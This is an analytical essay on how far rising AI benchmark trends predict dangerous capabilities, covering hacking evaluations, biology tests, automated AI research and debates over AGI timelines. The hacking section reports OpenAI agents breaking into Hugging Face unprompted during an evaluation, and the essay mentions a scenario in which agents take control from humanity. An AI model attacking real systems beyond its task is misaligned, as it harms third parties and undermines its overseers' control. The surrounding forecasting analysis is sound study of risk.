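The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it can often check whether a suspected flaw is real by building a working exploit, which saves human reviewers time. Cisco's chief security officer, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), credited the model with helping experienced staff reduce false positives.

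Hacking skills rose with the general trend, then got ahead of it in the spring of 2026, mostly in exploiting flaws. AISI thinks these skills increasingly come from general gains in autonomy and programming rather than from special training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, hacking is good evidence for premise 3, at least for skills close to programming. The trend was a poor predictor of when particular results would come, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

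The Zero Energy result is a direct measurement of whether a model can take over a hardened network that nobody is watching, so a forecaster who knows that result learns almost nothing more about the question from a rising index. The trend can still inform forecasts about harder, untested conditions, such as a network with a capable security team.

### From a simulated network to real damage

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out this level. The Zero Energy result closely resembles the definition, but the target was simulated.

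Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real-world attacker would also have to get round the developer's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid or outrun any security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of UK company networks on their own.

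Safeguards also work only on models that the developer controls. Haigh uses AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the best models in hacking, so he expects abilities like Astra's to be freely available during 2027. According to AISI, the gap was six to ten months in 2025. AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

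AI is already being used in real attacks, but so far the damage has not depended on the most advanced skills. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses. Their attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. Models well below the level of GPT-6 Astra could probably provide most of this help.

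In late November an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK's benefits and state pensions. The prime minister called it "AI-enabled", and some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The department said it had no evidence of lost customer data and that payments continued. The government has not identified the AI tools or finished its investigation, so the attack is weak evidence about what any particular model can do.

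In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The agents acted unprompted, without an outsider bypassing OpenAI's safeguards, so their tendency to attack a real system mattered as much as their ability to do it. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

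### Biology: knowledge tests and help for novices

Biological risk is harder to measure because the worry is what a person could do with a model's help. The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The questions are relevant to both legitimate and harmful work but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

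Even experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only part of the test, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That part has 107 questions and leaves out the 172 that need images, although interpreting a picture of a failing experiment is a large part of practical skill. The same report describes a newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers similar skills for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

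A model that scores above 21% has more of this written knowledge than the experts who took the test, at least under exam conditions, but the score doesn't show that it can run the experiment better than they can. An expert at the bench can look at the sample, repeat a step or ask a colleague. A model depends on what its user notices and describes, and a novice often won't know what to describe.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. The government's December 2025 summary states that systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. The finding about non-experts is closer to the real concern than any knowledge score. But the summary gives no success rates, and succeeding at some laboratory work falls far short of making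 a weapon.

To measure a model's help properly, researchers would give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group finish a harmless procedure that shares steps with a dangerous one. If 10% finished without the model and 20% with it, researchers would need about 400 people, 200 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. All of them would need laboratory space and supervision. By comparison, AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total at the median price.

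Partial help can also matter less than it seems. If a novice has a 50% chance of getting each of five independent steps right, about 3% of novices will finish. A model that makes one step certain raises this only to about 6%, while a model that raises the chance of success on every step to 75% raises it to about 24%. Knowledge tests don't measure which steps a novice gets wrong, so we can't use them to judge which case is closer to the truth.

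Developers have to decide whether to release their models, so they rate the risk themselves. Anthropic, for example, put Mythos 5.2 below its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google could not rule out several thresholds in its safety report's summary of the risk tests for that model. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard for a company's safety decisions but weak evidence about the model, since a company will use those words both for a model that is dangerous and for one that its tests are too crude to show is below the threshold.

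Models' written knowledge of biology has clearly kept up with the general rise in their scores, though a single comparison with PhD-level researchers doesn't show whether it came early or late. Their practical help for novices seems to be behind, or at least nobody has measured it precisely enough to say otherwise. This fits the idea that general scores are a poorer guide to skills a computer can't check. Researchers now measure knowledge directly instead of inferring it, but they have only begun to do the same for practical help, so forecasters still have to rely partly on the trend to predict it.

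Real-world harm is further off still. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, said in December that the agency was tracking the risk that rogue actors could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to CBS News. That was a warning about a possibility, not a report of an attack, though the agency may know things it can't publish.

### AI research inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

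The most detailed figures on automated AI research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the tasks its researchers gave them. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

We can estimate rough time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time, by fitting the two figures for each month with the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses. The horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's software tasks. But both horizons are much shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with a wide interval. The comparison is between different companies'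 models and rests on only four percentages, but a gap this large supports Naam's complaint that benchmark time horizons overstate what agents manage in real work.

OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). Those choices could raise the success rate if researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more of it, or lower it if they come to trust agents with harder work.

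Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the estimated success rate between August and October was 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents that can do most monitoring tasks save time, but they leave the more difficult work to people.

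OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. But they credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

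Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in October. Its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end speed-up in AI research, according to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The finding rests on a survey of 12 senior staff and several internal measures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to enter a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

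Google DeepMind also tracks its progress with an index built from 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the rate would match the low end of METR's estimate for Anthropic. It isn't statistically significant, but that isn't good evidence that nothing has changed, because the test can't distinguish an increase of this size from noise. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computation.

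The two companies' reports conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted finished tasks, while Google DeepMind looked for faster progress overall. If writing code takes up 30% of the time in a research project and agents make it ten times faster, the project takes 73% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.37 times. Even instant coding would speed up the project only 1.43 times, since people still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and decide what the results mean. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate, and possibly computation, to hold progress back as the rest speeds up.

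OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's figure for the wider industry is 14 points a year since late 2024. We would expect a faster rate if agents were speeding up research, but more computation would also produce one, and OpenAI had more computation too.

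Models have therefore become able to do short research tasks at about the pace of the general trend, though from a lower starting point than the benchmarks suggest. They cannot yet do research without people, and OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Direct measurement has begun to replace inference from the trend, but most of it is done by companies that choose the tasks, estimate the success rates and decide what to publish. Task success rates also don't directly measure the harm people fear in this case, which is having less time to respond to other dangers.

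## When another explanation makes the trend uninformative

We can test directly whether a model breaks into a simulated network or finishes a short research task, but we can't yet test whether the methods behind today's models will produce AI that finds new ideas for itself in any field. So forecasters who want to know that still look to the trend in scores. What they can learn from it depends on whether something else would have made the scores rise anyway.

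### Screening off and explaining away

A fact F screens off an observation E from a hypothesis H if E has no further bearing on H once we know F:

P(H given F and E) = P(H given F)

A falling barometer is evidence of a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings storms. Someone who already knows the air pressure from a weather station learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, though the storm may still be very likely. Similarly, someone who knows AISI's Zero Energy result learns nothing more from a rising index about whether models can take over a hardened network.

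Explaining away is a related effect in which finding one cause of an observation makes another cause less likely. Suppose there was a 30% chance of rain last night and, independently, a 30% chance that the sprinkler ran, and either would have soaked the lawn. The lawn is wet, so the probability of rain rises to 59%. If a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler was on all night, the probability of rain drops back to 30%. But if the sprinkler had reached only half the lawn and the whole lawn was wet, it probably rained too.

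Now suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the training method is general, meaning that it can lead to a system that learns whatever people can learn, including how to find new ideas. The forecaster thinks scores had a 0.8 probability of rising as they have if the method is general and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the forecast moves to 50%. The forecaster then realises that people wrote the text the models learn from, and that a method that only copies the skills recorded there would also raise scores. If copying makes the rise 0.7 likely without a general method, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the forecast should be 22%.

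| What the forecaster believes about copying | Probability of the rise if the method isn't general | Likelihood ratio | "General" moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would not produce the rise | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| There is an even chance that it would | 0.45 | 1.8 | 31% |
| It would | 0.7 | 1.1 | 22% |
| It predicts the rise as well as generality does | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |

So thinking of a rival explanation isn't enough to dismiss the trend. A forecaster who gives the rival a 50% chance of being right should still raise their forecast from 20% to 31%. The rival also has to explain the whole rise.

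### A debate about what justifies the induction

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argue about whether the trend has such a rival explanation. Both worry that advanced AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about how soon it might arrive. Demski gave about a 50% chance, and at one point 60%, that AI able to improve itself without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen's estimate for 2030 was about 1% or lower. They were arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Benson-Tilsen defines as AI that can work out how to work things out, as humanity has. That is a much higher bar than skill at hacking.

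Benson-Tilsen thinks people who expect AGI soon leave out a step. They see AI keep learning new tasks, and may grant that it is much worse at truly novel ones. They then conclude that current research will soon succeed at those too. "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" he asks. He suggests a few hidden premises that would justify it: models have been getting steadily more creative, they are fully creative already, or they don't need to be because they can help human researchers build something that is. Each premise needs its own evidence, and he says he rarely hears any.

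He starts from the view that a powerful mind probably needs several ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found those ideas through a vast search, and people have found few of them. Silicon doesn't contain them by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. If we don't know how many ideas are missing, we should spread our probability over many decades instead of concentrating it on the next five years.

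Demski compared GPT-1 in 2018 to an elementary school pupil, GPT-2 to a middle school pupil, GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus in 2024 to a graduate student. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that people produced nearly all the training data, so a method that learns from it could easily stall at their level. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

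### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen described a related mistake in an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. When language models began to do impressive things, people rightly concluded that the models were more generally intelligent than expected. They should also have concluded, as Yudkowsky did about GPT-3, that the tasks required less general intelligence than they had thought, which Benson-Tilsen calls the missing update.

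Suppose someone gives a new machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent and is 90% sure that fluent conversation requires general intelligence. For simplicity, assume that a generally intelligent machine would always converse fluently, and that any machine would if conversation didn't require general intelligence. If the machine converses fluently, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is generally intelligent from 10% to 53% and lowers the probability that conversation requires general intelligence from 90% to 47%. Someone who kept the second probability at 90% would wrongly conclude that the machine is about 91% likely to be generally intelligent. If the machine later fails at something that any generally intelligent machine could do, the person should conclude that fluent conversation doesn't require general intelligence.

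The essay also offers a reason why language models' performance misleads us. When a person makes sensible remarks about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can safely infer that they have a feel for the subject and could recognise the same structure somewhere new, or change the definition and guess what would follow. We can't infer this about a language model, because developers optimise models for tasks that are short, easy to score and have plenty of examples. Benson-Tilsen thinks the best signs of understanding come from work with none of those features.

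Demski accepted part of this. He had expected a machine this fluent to understand much more than it did. But he saw two possible explanations. Conversation may need less intelligence than he had thought, or today's models may be like the first aeroplanes, an early version of the right technology whose other abilities will come later. His forecast combined a short timeline based on the second explanation with a much longer one based on the first.

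### The open dam and the horse-drawn carriage

Demski explained his worry by imagining that he and Benson-Tilsen were watching water rise exponentially against a dam. For a long time the water was less than an inch deep, but now it is several feet deep, and Benson-Tilsen keeps saying that the dam is very high.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that the rise was alarming but added a second dam upstream to the analogy. Its reservoir is the store of human writing that models learn from. Somebody opened the gate a little, then a lot, and now it is fully open. He says the recent flood came from there, so the rapid rise is "explained away" by something that we can see is exhausted, and extending the curve makes no sense. Other tributaries may also have dams, and nobody knows how many there are, when they will open or how much water they hold. He considers that dangerous, but not a good reason for a 60% forecast.

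In his other image, a carriage's team doubles from one horse to two, four and eight, and someone extends the trend to predict a horse-drawn carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but through several new technologies rather than more horses. The steady rise in what vehicles could do was therefore little evidence about the limits of any one way of building them. This is close to the point about successive S-curves, but he draws a different conclusion. If each advance needs a new idea, we can't infer from the smooth overall trend when the particular idea needed for AGI will arrive.

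If scaling gains come from models learning to predict human text better, they should stop once there is little left to learn from it. This explanation did badly when tested and doesn't explain all of the gains. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, so better prediction of human text can't account for the difference. Pretraining loss then fell faster in 2026 than before, although developers may simply have put spare computation to use.

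Someone who doubts that the method is general can still explain the gains by practice instead of copying. Reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check should raise scores on such problems, whether or not the model becomes able to do anything else. So the ratio may still be close to 1 for abilities that nobody knows how to grade. But practice is itself a reason to expect further improvement in abilities like those the models practise.

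### Demski's replies

Demski's main answer was that the leading companies have shown they can change methods when one is no longer enough. They did so in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT after adding training on people's ratings of its answers, and in September 2024, with the first reasoning model. Each change raised the limit on performance. A model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write, and one trained on ratings is limited by how well people can tell good answers from bad. A model trained on checkable problems is limited by what can be tested, and people can test performance far above their own. He expected one or two more changes of this size before AI research assistants began to speed up research noticeably.

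If the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger, he would put the chance of AI better than people at almost everything at no more than 10%. His forecast therefore depends mostly on new methods, and the scaling record supports it only as a sign that companies keep finding such methods. He also expected the yearly chance to drop sharply after 2030 if such AI hadn't arrived by then, because investment can't go on growing at its recent rate.

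He thought AI might not need much creativity to be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen's reservoir might produce a second burst of progress if a model that had absorbed every published paper could quickly turn the ideas in them into working code. A professor's plan for an AI system might now take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If it took a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea and learn much faster which ones work. Benson-Tilsen agreed that tools would speed up research but doubted that they would more than double the speed of progress towards AGI. He said most researchers never have even one of the ideas that matter, and ten times as many free hours won't produce ten times as many of those ideas.

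They also argued about how to recognise creativity. Demski cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model was attaching a name to pieces it already had, whereas a child forms the idea of a chair before learning the word. Demski compared this to crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, since no achievement will ever count as creative if the word means whatever AI can't do yet. Benson-Tilsen thought Demski had misread the experiment and said that people keep offering weak results as proof of originality.

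Another participant, Mateusz, compared the debate to whack-a-mole. Demski could find a fix for each weakness Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect more weaknesses that nobody had named. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail to fix a weakness and try again, so they don't need a general solution. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the question of how long they will need to keep fixing weaknesses. By the end Demski had lowered the estimate to "something like 30%". Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how to get even that high without a working demonstration of the core parts.

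Demski had said at the start that his forecasts tended to range from single-digit years to decades, depending on whom he had talked to last. His forecast dropped by 20 points or more in this debate because he changed his view of which explanations of the record were plausible, not because a new model came out. Such a change can move a forecast more than several on-trend releases can.

### Skills that may never arrive

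In his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of AI that would work more like the human brain, described himself as someone who expects large language models (LLMs) to level off before they transform the world. In June 2026 he added a correction saying that he regretted the word "plateau" but stood by the idea. He claims that LLMs may keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter a great deal. He compares them to chess programs, which nobody expects to take over the world even though each new version of the program Stockfish easily beats the one before.

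A chess program would plateau at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. If the test contained only chess, we would see steady progress and no sign of what the program couldn't do. The same could happen with an AI index built from tasks that models can already partly do. If Byrnes is right, such an index will still keep rising, so its rise will not be evidence against him.

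One ability that Byrnes thinks is missing is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience, as people do, after its developer has finished training it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes his belief that no change to the later stages of training can turn a language model into a real continual learner. The commenter can't see what reason he would have for this belief, and suggests that it makes little sense for companies to build continual learning into their leading models while they train a new one every couple of months. Byrnes has withheld his full argument for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. That may be responsible, but it means others can only judge his conclusion by how well predictions based on it turn out.

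Byrnes insists that a limit to what language models can do would not make us safe. People would still be working on other kinds of AI, and ten or twenty years is long enough for someone to invent and refine a method that barely exists today. He would be slightly less worried if language models were enough to reach dangerous capabilities. So a forecaster who explains away the trend should only return to their prior, which for Byrnes was high.

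In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis expected AI to keep improving, but not to reach AGI by any known method. He noted that several recent products, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, had turned out largely as he expected. People who expected AGI soon could have said the same about many of those products, so neither side should claim them as support.

Ruthenis has also argued that current models give almost no information about how a truly general AI would behave, though he later conceded that he had put this too strongly. Today's models may lack the internal processes that would make such a system dangerous, so their good behaviour isn't very reassuring. Critics answered that researchers can learn a lot from careful experiments on today's models, and that an analogy with humans is no better unless people and future AI share the mechanism in question. If Ruthenis is right, a sceptic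 who thinks today's models are a different kind of thing from AGI also can't treat their weaknesses as strong evidence that AGI is far away.

### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models would probably not do in the next few years, though he thinks people often make that request to avoid engaging with an idea. They would not, on their own, come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. They would not do insightful science on their own. And they would not match 2025 models after training on 300 times less data, though he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He didn't predict that they would fail to prove hard theorems.

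At the time, Demski found models useful as an interactive textbook on category theory but unreliable on anything new. Their proofs looked plausible but contained a basic error, and with each new version the errors only became harder to spot. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow, largely removes that problem.

In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often pushes back against hype about AI, gave 3 to 1 odds that AI would not, by 2030, independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a similar cost to human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. Odds of 3 to 1 are fair if the chance of losing is 25%, so if that was his original estimate, a year of results had at least tripled his odds of losing. He had named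 a standard, a date and a judge in advance, so he could not easily explain the results away.

A larger result followed on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The Mathematical Association of America, in *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, thinks the model used approaches that mathematicians had already written about, and that its advantage was that it assumed Erdős was wrong and put in the effort. OpenAI, quoted in Physics World, said the model had brought unexpected and sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory to a question in elementary geometry. Both accounts could be true if the ideas were familiar in number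 theory but new to geometry.

A smaller case is harder to attribute to persistence. Liam Price, an amateur in England with no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem, number 1196. According to *Nature*, the strategy surprised specialists, unlike the strategies in other AI solutions. Physics World quotes one reader who called the proof a "Book Proof", Erdős's term for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down.

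The sceptical view was still common in August. Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported progress on prime numbers but none on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

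On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

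### Solving a problem and having the ideas

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, a person or an AI has now had such an idea, but we don't yet know how much of it came from Claude.

In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he had Claude working on two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified version of the problem, one of them "already new and shocking". He found the right setting in which to combine them, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. His main example is that, for a sum with X terms, Claude proposed a chain of √X transformations, a length he thought would astonish other mathematicians. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that he was not yet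 expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

So Claude was not working on its own, and one proof is not "many concepts". Benson-Tilsen's first prediction hasn't failed, but it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. His second hasn't clearly failed either, since people at OpenAI still help develop the ideas behind its new models. The mathematical results don't bear on his prediction about training data.

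Nobody can settle the first prediction until mathematicians understand the proof. For most of history, a proof convinced people because they followed its reasoning, so they learned that a result was true and why at the same time. With Lean, they can be certain of a result that nobody can explain. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understood it.

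People who look may find what Jonathan Keating of Oxford describes in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof relied on many things people had toyed with, but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This is close to what Demski called the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, everything that follows from combining what people already know. He thought models might reach it without being creative in Benson-Tilsen's sense, and that reaching it would be quite dangerous in itself.

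How much the Riemann proof should change a forecaster's mind depends on whether combining known ideas could have produced it. Suppose a proof by the end of 2026 had a 10% chance if the methods are general and a 2% chance if they can only recombine and search. The proof is then five times as likely if the methods are general, which would raise a forecaster's credence in that explanation from 20% to 56%. Someone who thinks recombination plus a proof checker was nearly as likely to succeed might replace the 2% with 8%. The ratio would then be 1.25, and the forecaster's credence would rise only to 24%. The proof was very surprising under either explanation, so the surprise alone doesn't tell us which is right.

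At least one sceptic had given that kind of answer in advance, in a LessWrong discussion of reasoning models. The commenter listed solving the Riemann hypothesis among the models' realistic benefits, but doubted that they would produce new frameworks such as probability theory. A computer can check a proof but not whether a way of thinking is useful. This forecast deserves more credit than one adjusted after the proof, but it also means the proof gave the commenter little reason to change their mind.

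When asked in an online discussion whether AI solutions to two other Erdős problems, 205 and 1051, had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen answered "Very little / hard to evaluate". He had avoided predicting that models wouldn't do "math research" because the phrase covers too much. He would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began to take many new concepts directly from models and build theories on them. Even then, he said, it might turn out that some interesting concepts can be found without much progress towards general intelligence. The question was about much smaller results than the Riemann proof, but his last remark lets him discount almost any result, which is the problem Demski had warned about.

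### What the rival explanations leave standing

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said people had named AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

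Evidence from software supports the part that both accounts share. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes rapid gains on large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author expected that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% chance of completing such tasks when they would take a person years or even decades, but would reach 90% reliability only on those that would take hours or days.

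These results favour Demski on the ceiling, because models now far exceed most people, and sometimes everyone, on tasks where success can be checked. They don't settle whether the methods are general, since practice on such tasks would produce many of the same results. But breaking into a network is also a checkable task, and it doesn't require an original theory of computing. A forecaster who fully accepts Benson-Tilsen's and Byrnes's explanations can therefore treat the trend as nearly uninformative about AGI and still expect models to become better hackers.

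## How much weight forecasters gave the trend, and how they fared

Forecasters have for years used scaling gains to estimate dates and probabilities, and enough of the dates have passed to check some of the forecasts. Some forecasters extend the trend until it crosses a level they think matters. Others estimate how much computation a very capable system would need and when somebody could afford it. Most forecasting tournament participants weigh the trend against base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened.

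### Extending the line

In January 2026 Cotra forecast how much METR's time horizon would grow by the end of the year. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast depended on which past years she used to estimate the doubling time.

| Years used | Doubling time | Implied time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
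| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | about 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | about 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Five weeks later METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, which now stands at 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. She thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. Nobody can score either forecast properly, because METR doesn't trust its own estimates above 16 hours. Its suite had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once, and METR had timed people on only five.

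To forecast danger from time horizons, a forecaster also has to say how long a horizon would have to be. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the group guessed that AI would need a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) describes the scenario as a detailed narrative that ends with superhuman agents able to take control from humanity. The group's forecasts now centre on a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

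If the trend holds, that range matters less than it seems. Going from two working weeks (80 hours) to three working months (about 500) takes 2.6 doublings, which is under a year at one doubling every four months and about a year and a half at one every seven. The forecast has a much bigger problem if no task length on METR's scale is enough because real jobs aren't made up of self-contained tasks like METR's. Witkin and Naam both make versions of this objection, which is the main published criticism.

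Cotra has a different doubt about the trend. Teams can usually split month-long software projects into smaller pieces, so agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to keep going on a project of any size, with some of them acting as managers. She expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, time horizons would shoot up and the old doubling time would no longer predict them.

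In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts. Progress had run at either 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on which of two forecast curves it used for comparison. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The speed-up of software research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the group had since revised its estimate of the initial speed-up. This is a respectable result, but 2025 was the easy part of the scenario, since the events people dispute come later.

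In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task suite and results from newly tested models. If one quarter's data can move the median by more than a year, the record leaves the date fairly uncertain.

### Counting the computation

Cotra's best-known forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated when transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes TAI as AI that produces a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution.

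Nobody knew how much computation would be enough to train such a system, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. Some started from the computation a human brain does. The highest, 10^45 operations, was for the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23. She combined the guesses into a weighted average, then projected how quickly developers would close the gap as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and better algorithms needed less computation. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the model's output as about an 8% chance that enough computation would be attainable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

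This method depends mainly on the assumption, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* states openly, that computation is the key bottleneck. If it is, somebody will find a way to use enough of it once developers can afford it.

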